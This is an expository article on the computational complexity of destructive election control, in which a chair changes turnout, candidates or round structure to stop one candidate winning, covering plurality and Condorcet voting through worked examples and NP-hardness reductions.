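# Destructive control of elections: how hard it is to make the winner lose under different voting rules

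## The attack and how its difficulty is measured

Destructive control is an attack in which the person running an election changes who votes, who stands or how the rounds are arranged to stop a particular candidate from winning. The attacker does not alter the votes that people cast. Researchers in computational social choice, a field that applies the theory of algorithms to voting and other collective decisions, study how much computation such an attack takes. The amount varies greatly between voting rules.

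Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005), in *Anyone but Him*, the paper that opened the subject, give an example with four candidates and seven voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | c, a, b, d |
| 2 | b, d, a, c |
| 2 | a, d, b, c |

Under plurality voting, each voter counts for their top candidate and the highest total wins, so c wins with three votes, against two each for a and b. Yet four of the seven voters rank c last, so c would lose one-on-one against any other candidate by four votes to three. Suppose the organiser dislikes c and announces a preliminary round between a and c, whose winner will then face b and d. The two supporters of b prefer a to c, so c loses the preliminary round by four votes to three. Candidate a then wins the final with five votes to b's two, although no voter's preferences have changed.

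An election (C, V) consists of a finite set C of candidates and a list V of votes. A vote is usually a ranking of all the candidates without ties, but under approval voting it is a yes or a no for each candidate. A voting rule maps each election to a set of winners, which may contain several candidates or, under some rules, none. When a candidate leaves the ballot, every candidate ranked below them in a vote moves up one place.

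The chair is the person or body that runs the election. In constructive control the chair wants to make a chosen candidate win, and in destructive control the chair wants to stop a chosen candidate, here always c, from winning. The chair cannot alter votes, which distinguishes control from manipulation, where voters misreport their own preferences, and from bribery. *Control and Bribery in Voting* (Faliszewski and Rothe, 2016) defines bribery as an outside agent paying voters to change their votes.

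The chair does, however, know every vote in advance. Hemaspaandra and colleagues consider this natural in many settings, such as a computer science department where people have argued for so long that everybody knows where everybody stands. A proof that control is hard under this assumption also applies to any broader model of partial information that includes full information as a special case. A proof that control is easy does not carry over in the same way, because a fast algorithm that reads all the votes is of little use to a chair who cannot see them.

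### Seven things a chair can do

Two of the actions concern turnout. The chair can add voters from a pool of people who have not yet registered, as a get-out-the-vote drive does, or delete voters. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2008) gives two examples of deletion: choosing a polling date that is inconvenient for one group, or a polling place that people can reach only by car. Hemaspaandra and colleagues give the example of a lecturer who hands out course evaluations on a day when some of the dissatisfied students are absent.

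As a formal yes/no question, destructive control by deleting voters looks like this:

> Given a set of candidates C, a candidate c in C, a list of voters V and a positive integer k ≤ |V|, can removing at most k voters from V ensure that c is not the unique winner?

For adding voters the input also contains a list W of unregistered voters, with k ≤ |W|:

> Is there a set of at most k voters in W whose registration ensures that c is not the unique winner?

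In the seven-voter election, k = 1 is enough either way. Deleting one of c's supporters leaves a, b and c tied on two votes each, and adding one supporter of a ties a with c on three.

The chair can also add or delete candidates. Added candidates come from a pool of possible entrants, known in the literature as spoiler candidates. The standard example, which Faliszewski and Rothe also use, is Ralph Nader's run in the US presidential election of 2000. Many people believe that Al Gore would have beaten George W. Bush without it. Their example of deleting candidates is a contender with poor polling numbers who is pressured or persuaded to withdraw. In the seven-voter election, c still wins if any one opponent withdraws. If a or b leaves, that candidate's two voters move to d, and c leads by three votes to two and two. If any two opponents withdraw, c loses to the remaining one by four votes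 to three.

In destructive deletion, the chair may not delete c. Hemaspaandra and colleagues added this restriction because the chair could otherwise always succeed by deleting c, and every voting rule whose winners are quick to compute would count as easy to attack. The constructive problem doesn't need the restriction, since the chair gains nothing by deleting the candidate it wants to win.

A smaller difference between definitions is whether the limit k applies to adding candidates. In their 1992 paper on control, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick limited how many candidates the chair could delete and how many voters the chair could add or delete, but let the chair add any number of candidates from the pool. They considered the difference a matter of taste. Faliszewski and colleagues disagreed, defined a version with a limit, and showed that for some voting rules the constructive problem is easy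 without the limit and hard with it. Both versions are now standard.

The remaining three actions split the election into two stages. In partition of voters, the chair divides the electorate into two groups, each group votes on all the candidates, and the winners from both groups meet in a final in which everybody votes, much as two subcommittees might each send a nominee to the full committee. Faliszewski and Rothe call this a very basic kind of gerrymandering, while *Complexity of Control by Partitioning Veto and Maximin Elections* describes the model as "remotely related" to gerrymandering. The more cautious wording seems right, because voters in real districts do not then choose among the district winners in a general vote.

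In partition of candidates, the action in the opening example, the chair sends some candidates into a preliminary round, and whoever survives joins the others in the final. *Control Complexity in Bucklin and Fallback Voting* (2011) compares this to sports tournaments in which last year's champion and the host team skip qualification. In run-off partition of candidates, the chair divides all the candidates into two groups, each group holds a preliminary round, and the survivors of both meet in the final. A committee chair who decides which proposals to group together has some of this power. In both kinds of candidate partition, the whole electorate votes in every round.

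All three partitions need a convention for ties in a first-round election. Under ties-eliminate (TE), only a candidate who wins the first round outright goes forward, so a tie sends nobody. Under ties-promote (TP), everyone who ties for first place goes forward. The difference can decide the result. Take the seven voters again, and put a's two supporters in one group with one supporter of c, and b's two supporters in the other group with the remaining two supporters of c. The first group nominates a, and in the second b and c tie. Under TE, a is the only candidate in the final and wins. Under TP all three go through, and c wins the final by three votes to two and two, exactly as before. (A chair working under TP would have to choose another split. Putting a's two supporters in a group of their own does it: a and c then reach the final, and a wins by four votes to three.)

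### When c counts as beaten

The formal questions above use the phrase "the unique winner", which reflects a choice between two models. In the unique-winner model, the chair succeeds as soon as c no longer wins alone, so a tie for first place is enough. In the nonunique-winner model, c must not be among the winners at all. In the example with seven voters, deleting one supporter of c produces a three-way tie, which is a success only in the unique-winner model. Deleting two supporters leaves c with one vote against two each for a and b, which is a success in both models.

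The survey *Control in Computational Social Choice* (2025) gives a similar example. A new chair does not care who wins an association's presidency as long as candidate d does not win alone. The chair deletes one of the four candidates, and the remaining three, including d, tie. The attack succeeds because d is not the sole winner.

A destructive chair succeeds by forcing a tie for first place, mostly because of precedent. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick asked in 1992 whether the chair could make a candidate the only winner, and work on destructive control kept their convention so that readers could compare the two sets of results. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2006), in *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems*, say that such choices are largely a matter of taste. According to Faliszewski and Rothe, the difficulty of a control problem is usually the same whether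 winning means being the only winner or includes tying for first, though the proofs need small changes.

Adding candidates has two forms, with and without a limit. Each of the three partitions also has two, one for each rule for ties, and the other three actions have one each, so there are eleven forms. Each form can be combined with either of two goals and either of two winner models, which gives 44 control types. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues, 2026) gives the same number for the types that researchers now treat as standard.

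### Easy problems and hard ones

With seven voters, a chair can find the right attack by trying every option, but this soon becomes impractical in larger elections. A chair with a pool of 40 possible spoiler candidates has 2⁴⁰ sets of entrants to check, about 1.1 trillion, and a computer that tests a billion sets per second would finish in under twenty minutes. With 100 possible entrants, the same computer would take roughly 40 trillion years. The question is therefore whether a faster method can find the attack without checking every set.

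Computer scientists class a problem as easy if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, on an input of length n, it takes at most a constant times some fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps does not, because 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every such power. The class P contains the yes/no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly on every input. Whether c wins a given plurality election is a question in P, because answering it only requires counting the votes.

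The class NP contains the yes/no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, though finding the proof may be hard. Rothe's lecture slides, *Preference Aggregation by Voting*, illustrate this with students and courses. Four students, numbered 1 to 4, attend five courses, whose class lists are {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. Is there a group of at most two students that includes somebody from every course? Students 2 and 4 form such a group, as anyone can confirm by checking the five lists. One student is not enough, because the first two courses have no student in common. The general problem, with any number of students and courses and any limit k on the size of the group, is called Hitting Set. Checking a proposed group is always quick, but the number of possible groups can grow exponentially, as does the number of sets of spoiler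 candidates.

Every control problem is in NP, provided that the voting rule is quick to compute. If the answer is yes, the proof is the chair's plan, such as a list of voters to delete or the two groups of a partition. Anyone can check the plan by carrying it out on paper and counting the votes.

Researchers use reductions to compare the difficulty of two problems. A polynomial-time reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure r that turns every instance x of A into an instance r(x) of B, such that the answer to x is yes exactly when the answer to r(x) is yes. Anyone with a fast algorithm for B can then solve A quickly by translating each instance of A into one of B and solving that, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

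Hitting Set is NP-complete, so reducing it to a control problem is enough to show that the control problem is NP-hard. The proof starts from an arbitrary Hitting Set instance and builds an election whose candidates and votes let the chair stop c exactly when a small enough hitting set exists. A chair who could always solve the control problem quickly could then also solve Hitting Set quickly, and with it every other problem in NP.

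Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm answers an NP-hard question correctly on every input. A proof of NP-hardness does not show how many inputs are hard, or whether real elections are among them.

### The verdicts

Most results in this literature classify a voting rule as immune, susceptible, vulnerable or resistant to a type of control. A rule is immune to a type of destructive control if the chair can never use it to stop a unique winner from being the unique winner. It is immune to a type of constructive control if the chair can never use it to turn a candidate who is not the unique winner into the unique winner. The 2025 survey gives an example of constructive immunity. If a rule elects only a candidate who beats every rival head to head, adding rivals cannot help a candidate who already fails that test, so the rule is immune to constructive control by adding candidates.

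A rule that is not immune to an attack is susceptible to it, which means only that the attack sometimes works. One successful example is enough to prove susceptibility, and the seven-voter election is such an example for plurality under both kinds of candidate partition. Two further terms describe how hard it is for the chair to tell when the attack works.

A susceptible rule is vulnerable if a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether the attack can succeed. That algorithm need not show the chair how to carry out the attack, so Hemaspaandra and colleagues use the stronger term "certifiably vulnerable" for rules where a polynomial-time algorithm also produces a best attack. For attacks that add or delete voters or candidates, a best attack is one that adds or deletes the fewest. For partitions, any split that works will do. Every vulnerability they prove is of this stronger kind.

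A susceptible rule is resistant if deciding whether the attack can succeed is NP-hard. The 2007 journal version of *Anyone but Him* uses "NP-complete" in the definition, following the 1992 usage, but notes that "NP-hard" would be more natural. The choice makes no difference for the rules it studies, because their control problems are all in NP. It matters for rules under which finding the winner is itself a hard problem.

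If a voting rule is immune and its winners are quick to compute, the control problem is computationally easy. No action can help the chair, so the answer is yes exactly when c already fails to win alone, which can be checked by counting the votes once. It follows that if a control problem is NP-hard for a rule whose winners are quick to compute, the rule cannot be immune unless P equals NP. Hemaspaandra and colleagues nevertheless prove susceptibility separately in every case, by an explicit election or by a general theorem, so that their susceptibility results do not depend on the unproved assumption that P differs from NP.

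Faliszewski and Rothe call immunity to voter control "utterly undesirable", since enough new voters with the same favourite should be able to make that candidate win. Immunity to changes in the list of candidates is much easier to defend.

### From choosing the winner to blocking one

The idea that computation might protect elections arose in response to a result from the 1970s. Gibbard and Satterthwaite had shown that under any reasonable voting rule, some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) presented a rule under which the winner is quick to compute, but a would-be manipulator who knows everyone else's preferences faces an NP-complete problem. Manipulation remains possible in principle, but the hope is that nobody can work out how to do it. Faliszewski and colleagues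 use the example of a committee chair, arguing that if finding the rigged procedure would take a million years of computing, then for practical purposes nobody can rig the committee.

Three years later, in "How Hard Is It to Control an Election?" (1992), the same three authors applied the idea to the people who run elections. The paper introduced the seven actions and studied them, always with a constructive goal, for plurality and for Condorcet voting, which elects a candidate only if that candidate beats every other in a head-to-head majority contest. Faliszewski and colleagues later found that two of the proofs for Condorcet voting relied on voters who rank some candidates equally, which the model does not allow, and they proved both results again by other means. For one of its results on partition of voters, the 1992 paper also required the chair to find a split that produced no first-round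 ties. Hemaspaandra and colleagues replaced this requirement with TE and TP, and found that the choice between the two can determine whether a problem is easy or hard.

*Anyone but Him* appeared at the AAAI conference in 2005 and, in full, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2007. It analyzed destructive control by all seven actions under plurality and Condorcet voting, extended the analysis to approval voting, and settled the remaining constructive cases for the three rules.

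The paper studies the weaker goal of blocking one candidate, even though a rational chair would presumably rather choose the winner, because blocking may be feasible when choosing the winner is not. Consider adding or deleting voters under a rule that always elects somebody. Candidate c fails to win alone exactly when at least one rival wins or ties for first place. A chair who can quickly decide whether a given rival could be brought that far can therefore solve the destructive problem by checking each rival in turn. With ties handled this way, the destructive problem is never much harder than the constructive one, and it can be much easier, since any rival will do. The results for Condorcet voting support this, as all four actions that are not vulnerable to a constructive chair are vulnerable to a destructive one.

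They also think the goal is common, since people often care more about keeping one candidate out than about who gets in. The paper's title comes from this attitude. As real examples of control, they cite turnout advertising, alleged voter suppression and the way committee chairs group alternatives.

Their other motive comes from computing. By 2005 researchers had proposed using voting to help software agents agree on plans, recommender systems pool tastes, and search services merge the rankings of several engines and filter out spam. These elections might have thousands or millions of "voters" and "candidates". Faliszewski and colleagues add that a system of agents could hold hundreds of elections every minute, too many for anyone to check each one for a rigged procedure. They also argue that NP-hardness is a better barrier to cheating by software agents than by people, because an agent has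 only its computing power to rely on and no human intuition.

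## Plurality voting

Plurality voting counts only first choices, so a chair who adds or deletes voters changes the totals one vote at a time and can quickly work out the fewest changes needed to stop c. A chair who changes the list of candidates can move large blocks of votes at once, because voters switch when a new favourite enters or an old one leaves. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a change can stop c is NP-complete. Deciding whether splitting the voters into two groups can stop c is easy under one convention for first-round ties and NP-complete under the other. All of these results are the same for a constructive chair.

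### Adding and deleting voters

Suppose c has ten first-place votes, a has seven and b has four. A chair who can delete voters should delete three supporters of c, which leaves c and a tied on seven. In general, the chair finds the rival with the most first-place votes and deletes enough supporters of c to bring c down to that rival's total. If this takes at most k deletions, the answer to the control question is yes.

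No plan with fewer deletions works, because deleting a voter reduces c's lead over a rival by at most one vote, and only if that voter supports c. Since c leads every rival by at least three votes, two deletions cannot produce a tie. The algorithm reports failure if only c has first-place votes, because the chair could then force a tie only by deleting every voter.

Adding voters takes slightly more care, because the chair can use only the people in the pool. Suppose the pool contains two supporters of a and six of b. Candidate a needs three more votes to tie with c, and b needs six. The pool has too few supporters of a, so the smallest successful plan is to register all six supporters of b, which ties b with c at ten votes. The general algorithm lists the rivals by how many votes they need to catch c, starting with the fewest, takes the first one who has that many supporters in the pool,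 and adds exactly that many of them.

This plan also adds the fewest voters possible. Each new voter adds one vote to one candidate and doesn't lower c's score. To tie c, a rival must therefore make up the whole deficit with their own supporters from the pool, so registering anyone else is unnecessary. The algorithm picks the rival with the smallest deficit that their supporters in the pool can cover. Hemaspaandra and colleagues call this method "smart greedy" and the one for deletion "dumb greedy", since a chair who deletes voters never has to check a pool.

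In the nonunique-winner model, a tie is not enough to make c lose, so each attack has to delete or add one more voter. The chair has to delete four supporters of c, leaving c with six votes to a's seven. The attack by adding voters fails, because b now needs seven new supporters and the pool has only six.

A constructive chair can also find the best plan quickly, but that plan may require many more changes. To make b the only winner by deleting voters, the chair has to cut both c and a down to three votes, which takes eleven deletions instead of the destructive chair's three.

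Faliszewski and colleagues give examples of both attacks. A party adds voters when it sends vans on election day to fetch likely supporters who might otherwise stay home. A broadcaster who wanted Al Gore to win in 2000 could have deleted voters by calling Florida for him while the more conservative Panhandle was still voting, since people there might have thought the state was lost and not bothered to vote.

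### Voters who come in groups

The greedy algorithms assume that the chair picks voters one by one, but a van or a broadcast reaches many people at once. Kellerhals, Korenwein and colleagues (2017), in *On the Computational Complexity of Variants of Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections*, studied plurality elections in which each voter brings along a bundle of others. The chair might pay a speaker who persuades a whole audience to vote or to stay at home. The limit k then applies to the number of speakers.

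If bundles can overlap, stopping c becomes hard even with only two candidates. Suppose everyone in the pool supports c's one rival. The chair wants k bundles that together contain as many different people as possible, and a second large bundle is useless if it contains the same people as the first. Choosing these bundles is a covering problem much like Hitting Set.

If no two bundles overlap, the destructive problem is easy again, while the constructive one remains hard. Each bundle changes c's lead over a given rival by a fixed amount, which is the number of c's supporters in the bundle minus the number of the rival's. The chair can rank the bundles by this amount, take the best k, and repeat the calculation for every rival. A constructive chair has to get the chosen candidate past all rivals at once, and a bundle that helps against one may hurt against another. Kellerhals and colleagues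 found that the destructive problem is also easy, and the constructive one hard, when bundles contain at most three people and are mutual, meaning that each voter brings along exactly those who would bring them.

### Adding candidates

An extra candidate may take votes from c, but may also take votes from the rival who is best placed to beat c. The chair has to find a set of spoilers that takes more votes from c than from that rival, and the number each spoiler takes from either one depends on who else is running.

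The proof that this is NP-complete uses a reduction from Hitting Set, the problem of choosing at most k students so that every course has at least one of them. B is the set of m students, and the n class lists are subsets of B. For example, let B = {b1, b2, b3}, let the subsets be {b1, b2} and {b2, b3}, and let k = 1. The answer is yes, because b2 is in both subsets, and b2 is the only student who is.

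Hemaspaandra and colleagues turn each member of B into a spoiler candidate. Two further candidates, c and w, are on the ballot from the start, and w is the only one who can ever beat c. The voters are as follows, where "the rest" may come in any order:

| Ranking | Number of voters | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| c, w, the rest | 2(m − k) + 2n(k + 1) + 4 | 16 |
| w, c, the rest | 2n(k + 1) + 5 | 13 |
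| the members of a subset, c, the rest | 2(k + 1) for each subset | 4 for each of 2 subsets |
| a single spoiler, w, the rest | 2 for each spoiler | 2 for each of 3 spoilers |

With no spoilers on the ballot, the eight voters who prefer the members of some subset fall back on c, and the six who prefer a single spoiler fall back on w. Candidate c therefore wins by 24 votes to 19. The chair has eight sets of spoilers to choose from, including the empty one:

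| Spoilers added | Votes for c | Votes for w | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 24 | 19 | c |
| b1 | 20 | 17 | c |
| b2 | 16 | 17 | w |
| b3 | 20 | 17 | c |
| any two | 16 | 15 | c |
| all three | 16 | 13 | c |

No spoiler ever gets more than ten votes. Adding b1 takes four votes from c and two from w, which is not enough to put w ahead, because the four voters attached to {b2, b3} still vote for c. Adding b2 instead takes all eight borrowed votes from c and only two from w. If b1 is then added as well, c has no more borrowed votes to lose, but w loses another two votes and is no longer ahead.

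The chair can therefore stop c only by adding b2 alone, which is also the only solution to the Hitting Set instance. The same holds for every instance. If the chair adds a set B′ of spoilers that misses ℓ of the subsets, then

score(w) − score(c) = 1 + 2(k − |B′|) − 2(k + 1)ℓ.

If B′ misses any subset, the last term is at least 2k + 2 and the difference is negative, however few spoilers the chair has added. If B′ misses none, the difference is positive exactly when B′ has at most k members. So w beats c exactly when B′ is a hitting set with at most k members. The difference is always odd, so c and w never tie, and the proof works in both winner models.

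The limit k follows from the votes, because each additional spoiler takes two votes from w. The proof therefore applies whether the chair may add any number of candidates or at most k. *Control in Computational Social Choice* lists plurality as resistant in both versions.

The reduction is quick to carry out because the election has only 4m − 2k + 6n(k + 1) + 9 voters. For 100 students, 100 courses and a limit of ten, that is 6,989 voters.

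A chair who greedily keeps adding whichever spoiler helps most can fail here, as the construction also shows. Suppose there are six subsets, three spoilers x, y and z, and a limit of k = 2. Spoiler x belongs to subsets 1, 2 and 3, y belongs to subsets 4, 5 and 6, and z belongs to subsets 1, 2, 4 and 5. At first c leads w by 78 votes to 47. Adding z cuts this to 54–45, while adding x or y would cut it only to 60–45, so a greedy chair adds z. But x and y are both still needed to draw off the voters attached to subsets 3 and 6, and with all three spoilers running, c wins by 42 votes to 41. Adding only x and y would have made w win by 43 votes to 42.

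### Deleting and partitioning candidates

The same election shows that the other attacks through candidates are hard, because one property covers them all. When c runs against any selection of the other candidates, c fails to win alone only if the opponents are w and a hitting set with at most k members. If w is missing, c gets the votes of those who rank w first and c second. In the example, this gives c at least 29 of the 43 votes, so c wins whichever spoilers run.

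When the chair controls the election by deleting candidates, all five candidates start on the ballot, and c leads w by 16 votes to 13. The chair may delete at most m − k candidates, or two in the example. Deleting b1 and b3 leaves b2, and w wins by 17 votes to 16. Deleting only one spoiler leaves c ahead by 16 to 15. A chair who could find the right deletions in every such election could solve Hitting Set.

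For partition of candidates, the chair sends c, w and b2 into the preliminary round. Candidate w wins it by one vote and advances to face b1 and b3, so c is eliminated. Conversely, if some partition stops c, then c did not win alone in one of the rounds in which it stood, and we can obtain a hitting set from its opponents in that round.

In a run-off partition, c, w and b2 form one group and b1 and b3 the other, and the argument is the same. *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems* (2012) points out that the two attacks are the same decision problem under TP. Since c never ties for first place in these rounds, the proofs hold under both TE and TP.

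### Splitting the voters

In partition of voters, the chair doesn't touch the ballot paper, but the split determines who reaches the final. Faliszewski and colleagues compare it to party primaries in some American states, where the members of each party choose a nominee and all registered voters then choose between the nominees. (The comparison assumes that there are no independent voters.)

Take the 21 voters again, with ten for c, seven for a and four for b. The chair puts seven supporters of c and all seven supporters of a in one group, and everyone else in the other:

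| Group | c | a | b | Advances under TE | Advances under TP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 7 | 0 | nobody | c and a |
| Second | 3 | 0 | 4 | b | b |

Under TE, the tie in the first group eliminates both c and a. Candidate b, who has the fewest first-place votes, is alone in the final and wins. Under TP, all three reach the final, and c wins with ten votes to seven for a and four for b.

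The TE attack works whenever c's first-place votes do not exceed those of the next two candidates combined. Call the runner-up d and the third-placed candidate e. The test is then

score(c) ≤ score(d) + score(e).

If it holds, the chair puts all of d's supporters in the first group with an equal number of c's supporters, so that c and d tie. The second group contains score(c) − score(d) supporters of c, which is at most score(e), so c cannot be the sole winner there either. In the example, 10 ≤ 7 + 4. The chair needs to know only the voters' first choices, because c never reaches the final.

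If c had eleven supporters, the test would still hold, but c and b would tie in the second group with four votes each. Nobody would reach the final, so the election would have no winner. That is a success for a destructive chair but not for a chair who wants b to win, and no split in that election makes b win. With ten supporters of c, the split above achieves both goals.

If the test fails, c must be the sole winner of at least one group. Otherwise, in each group, some rival would have at least as many votes as c. If these were two different rivals, their combined votes would at least equal c's, so the test would have succeeded. If they were the same rival, that rival would have at least as many votes as c overall, so c would not have been the sole winner of the original election.

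So c reaches the final, and the chair needs the other group to send a candidate who can at least tie with c there. The second test is therefore whether some rival has at least one first-place vote and is preferred to c by at least half of all voters. If so, the chair can put that rival's supporters in their own group. The rival wins that group, c wins the other, and c does not win the final alone. Suppose c has five supporters, a, b and d have two each, and everyone who does not support c ranks c last. The first test fails, since 5 > 2 + 2. But if a's two supporters form one group and the other nine voters form the second, a meets c in the final and wins by six votes to five.

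The requirement of at least one first-place vote corrects an error in *Anyone but Him*. The paper's test instead has a condition on the scores of the remaining candidates, which a rival with no first-place votes can meet. Suppose four voters rank c first, and four others each have a different favourite but all rank d second and c third. Candidate d ties with c head to head, so the published test accepts d, but no group of voters will ever nominate d. Both tests take polynomial time, so the correction does not affect the verdict.

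With only three candidates, the second test never helps. If c has more first-place votes than the other two combined, c has a majority and beats either of them in a final.

Ties can also let very weak candidates win. Hemaspaandra and colleagues give an example with five voters, in which two candidates have two supporters each and a third has one. The chair puts the third candidate's only supporter in a group alone. The remaining two candidates tie in the other group, which eliminates them both, so the third candidate wins.

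### Why promoting ties makes the problem hard

Under TE, each group sends at most one candidate to the final, so an algorithm can quickly check every possible final. Under TP, a group can send any number of candidates if they tie, and the chair can use this to choose who stands in the final.

Suppose the chair of the 43-voter election puts just two voters in one group, one who ranks w first and one who ranks b2 first and w second. Candidates w and b2 tie with one vote each, so both advance. The other 41 voters nominate c. Everybody votes in the final between c, w and b2, and w wins by 17 votes to 16. The chair can send any set of spoilers to the final by putting one supporter of each into the small group. Splitting the voters therefore gives the chair the same choice as adding candidates, and that choice is just as hard.

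This argument still has one gap, because the chair might be able to eliminate c in the first round without a hitting set. In the example, if all eight voters attached to the two subsets put b2 first, b2 has ten supporters and w has thirteen. The chair can split c's sixteen supporters equally, so that w beats c 13 to 8 in one group and b2 beats c 10 to 8 in the other.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues close the gap by making c stronger. They add k + 1 new members to each subset, none of which belongs to any other subset. This doesn't change the answer to the Hitting Set question, because any original member of the same subset can replace a new one. The example gains four spoilers, for a total of seven. The formulas now give c 24 supporters, while w still has 13 and no spoiler has more than 10. Two rivals would need at least 26 supporters between them to beat c in both groups, one more than c in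 each group, but they have at most 23. Candidate c therefore always reaches the final, and the chair can make c lose only by sending w and a hitting set of at most k members there too. With b2 as the only spoiler in the final, w wins by 25 votes to 24.

Whenever the attack succeeds in these elections, the chair can make w the only winner. The proof therefore shows that both the destructive and the constructive problems are NP-complete under TP.

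Neither convention for ties is always safer for c. In the enlarged election, the chair can stop c under TP, as just described, but not under TE. Under TE, the first test fails because 24 > 13 + 10, and the second fails because c beats w head to head by 32 votes to 27 and beats every spoiler more easily. The reverse can happen in the election with 21 voters. If the supporters of a and of b all have c as their second choice, no split stops c under TP, but the split into groups of fourteen and seven stops c under TE.

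### Elections with few candidates or few voters

The hardness proofs need elections with both many candidates and many voters. With ten possible spoilers there are only 1,024 sets to try, and a computer can count the votes for each almost instantly. Splitting the voters under TP is also easy when there are few candidates, because only the number of each candidate's supporters in each group matters in the first round. If three candidates have ten, seven and four supporters, the chair has only 11 × 8 × 5 = 440 splits to check, even though there are about two million ways to divide 21 people into a first and a second group. For a fixed number of candidates, this count grows only polynomially with the number of voters. NP-completeness is therefore little protection in an ordinary public election, which may have millions of voters but rarely has more than a few serious candidates.

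The opposite case, with many candidates and few voters, is common in committees. *Elections with Few Voters* (Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a university department where a handful of people choose among hundreds of job applicants.

Under plurality, destructive control by adding or deleting candidates is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the number of voters. An algorithm solves the problem in time f(v) · p(s), where v is the number of voters, s is the size of the input and p is a polynomial. The function f may grow extremely fast, but it does not depend on the number of candidates. If a committee of five votes on applicants, the running time therefore grows only polynomially with the number of applicants.

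The algorithm for adding candidates groups the possible spoilers by a "signature", such as the set of voters who rank the spoiler above some given candidate. Spoilers with the same signature have the same effect, so the chair needs to consider only one from each group. With five voters, there are only 32 such sets, so hundreds of possible spoilers fall into a small number of groups.

The results for the two goals differ here too. Chen and colleagues proved that no such algorithm exists for a constructive chair who adds candidates, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Such an algorithm does exist for a constructive chair who deletes candidates.

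Bundling can affect the complexity of candidate control, as it does for voter control. A hiring committee that rejects one applicant for a thin publication record may have to reject everyone with a thinner one. When each deletion removes a whole bundle of candidates, stopping c from winning under plurality is NP-hard with only three voters. Destructive control by adding bundles of candidates remains fixed-parameter tractable.

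For elections that are large in both respects, NP-completeness does not settle how hard typical cases are or whether a chair could make do with an approximate solution. *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting* (2012) reports experiments on typical cases, and *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (2025) studies approximation.

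## Condorcet voting

Condorcet voting elects a candidate only if that candidate beats every rival head to head, meaning that more than half of the voters rank the candidate above that rival. This candidate is called the Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who believed in the eighteenth century that such a candidate should win. An election cannot have two Condorcet winners, because each would have to beat the other, but it may have none. Suppose one voter ranks three candidates a, b, c, a second ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two votes to one, so nobody wins. This is an example of the Condorcet paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle even though every voter has a consistent ranking.

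A Condorcet winner may have few first-choice votes. In Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022, Nick Begich had the fewest first-choice votes of three candidates. Todd and Volić (2026) point out in *BallotRank* that he was nevertheless the Condorcet winner, because he would have beaten both Mary Peltola and Sarah Palin one-on-one. Peltola won the seat under Alaska's rules and would also have won under plurality.

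The table shows how hard each kind of control is under Condorcet voting. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick gave the results for constructive control in 1992, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues added those for destructive control.

| Action | Destructive chair | Constructive chair |
|---|---|---|
| Adding voters | vulnerable | resistant |
| Deleting voters | vulnerable | resistant |
| Partition of voters | vulnerable | resistant |
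| Adding candidates | vulnerable | immune |
| Deleting candidates | immune | vulnerable |
| Partition of candidates | immune | vulnerable |
| Run-off partition of candidates | immune | vulnerable |

The results for constructive and destructive control differ in every row. A destructive chair can quickly plan the four attacks that are hard or impossible for a constructive chair, but can never succeed with the three that are easy for a constructive chair.

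Condorcet voting never produces more than one winner, so the conventions that complicated plurality make no difference here. In a first round, ties-eliminate and ties-promote are in effect the same rule, as *Control in the Presence of Manipulators* (2013) notes. The unique-winner and nonunique-winner models are also equivalent.

### Deleting and adding voters

Hemaspaandra and colleagues use an election with seven voters:

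| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | c, a, b |
| 2 | c, a, b |
| 3 | c, b, a |
| 4 | b, a, c |
| 5 | b, c, a |
| 6 | a, b, c |
| 7 | a, c, b |

Candidate c beats both a and b by four votes to three, so c is the Condorcet winner. If the chair deletes voter 1, both contests become 3–3 ties and c no longer wins. Deleting any other voter who does not rank c last also stops c from winning, since it leaves c tied with at least one rival.

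In general, the chair finds the rival over whom c has the smallest pairwise margin and deletes that many voters who prefer c to that rival, which produces a tie. Fewer deletions are not enough because, as under plurality, each one lowers any margin by at most one.

The method for adding voters is also almost the same as for plurality. Among the rivals who could close their gap to c with voters from the pool, the chair picks the one with the smallest gap. The new voters only have to rank that rival above c, whereas under plurality they must have the rival as their favourite.

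A constructive chair faces a much harder problem, because the chosen candidate has to beat every other candidate at once. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that the deletion problem is NP-hard by a reduction from Exact Cover by Three-Sets. That NP-complete problem is to decide, given 3k elements and a list of three-element sets, whether k of the sets together contain every element exactly once. In a small example of the reduction, the elements are b1 to b6, the sets are {b1, b2, b3}, {b4, b5, b6} and {b1, b2, b4}, and the chair wants p to win by deleting at most two voters.

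| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | c, b1, b2, b3, p, b4, b5, b6 |
| 2 | c, b4, b5, b6, p, b1, b2, b3 |
| 3 | c, b1, b2, b4, p, b3, b5, b6 |
| 4 | b3, b5, b6, p, b1, b2, b4, c |
| 5 | p, b1, b2, b3, b4, b5, b6, c |

Three of the five voters rank c first, so c is the Condorcet winner. A destructive chair can delete any one of these three voters, which leaves c and p tied 2–2.

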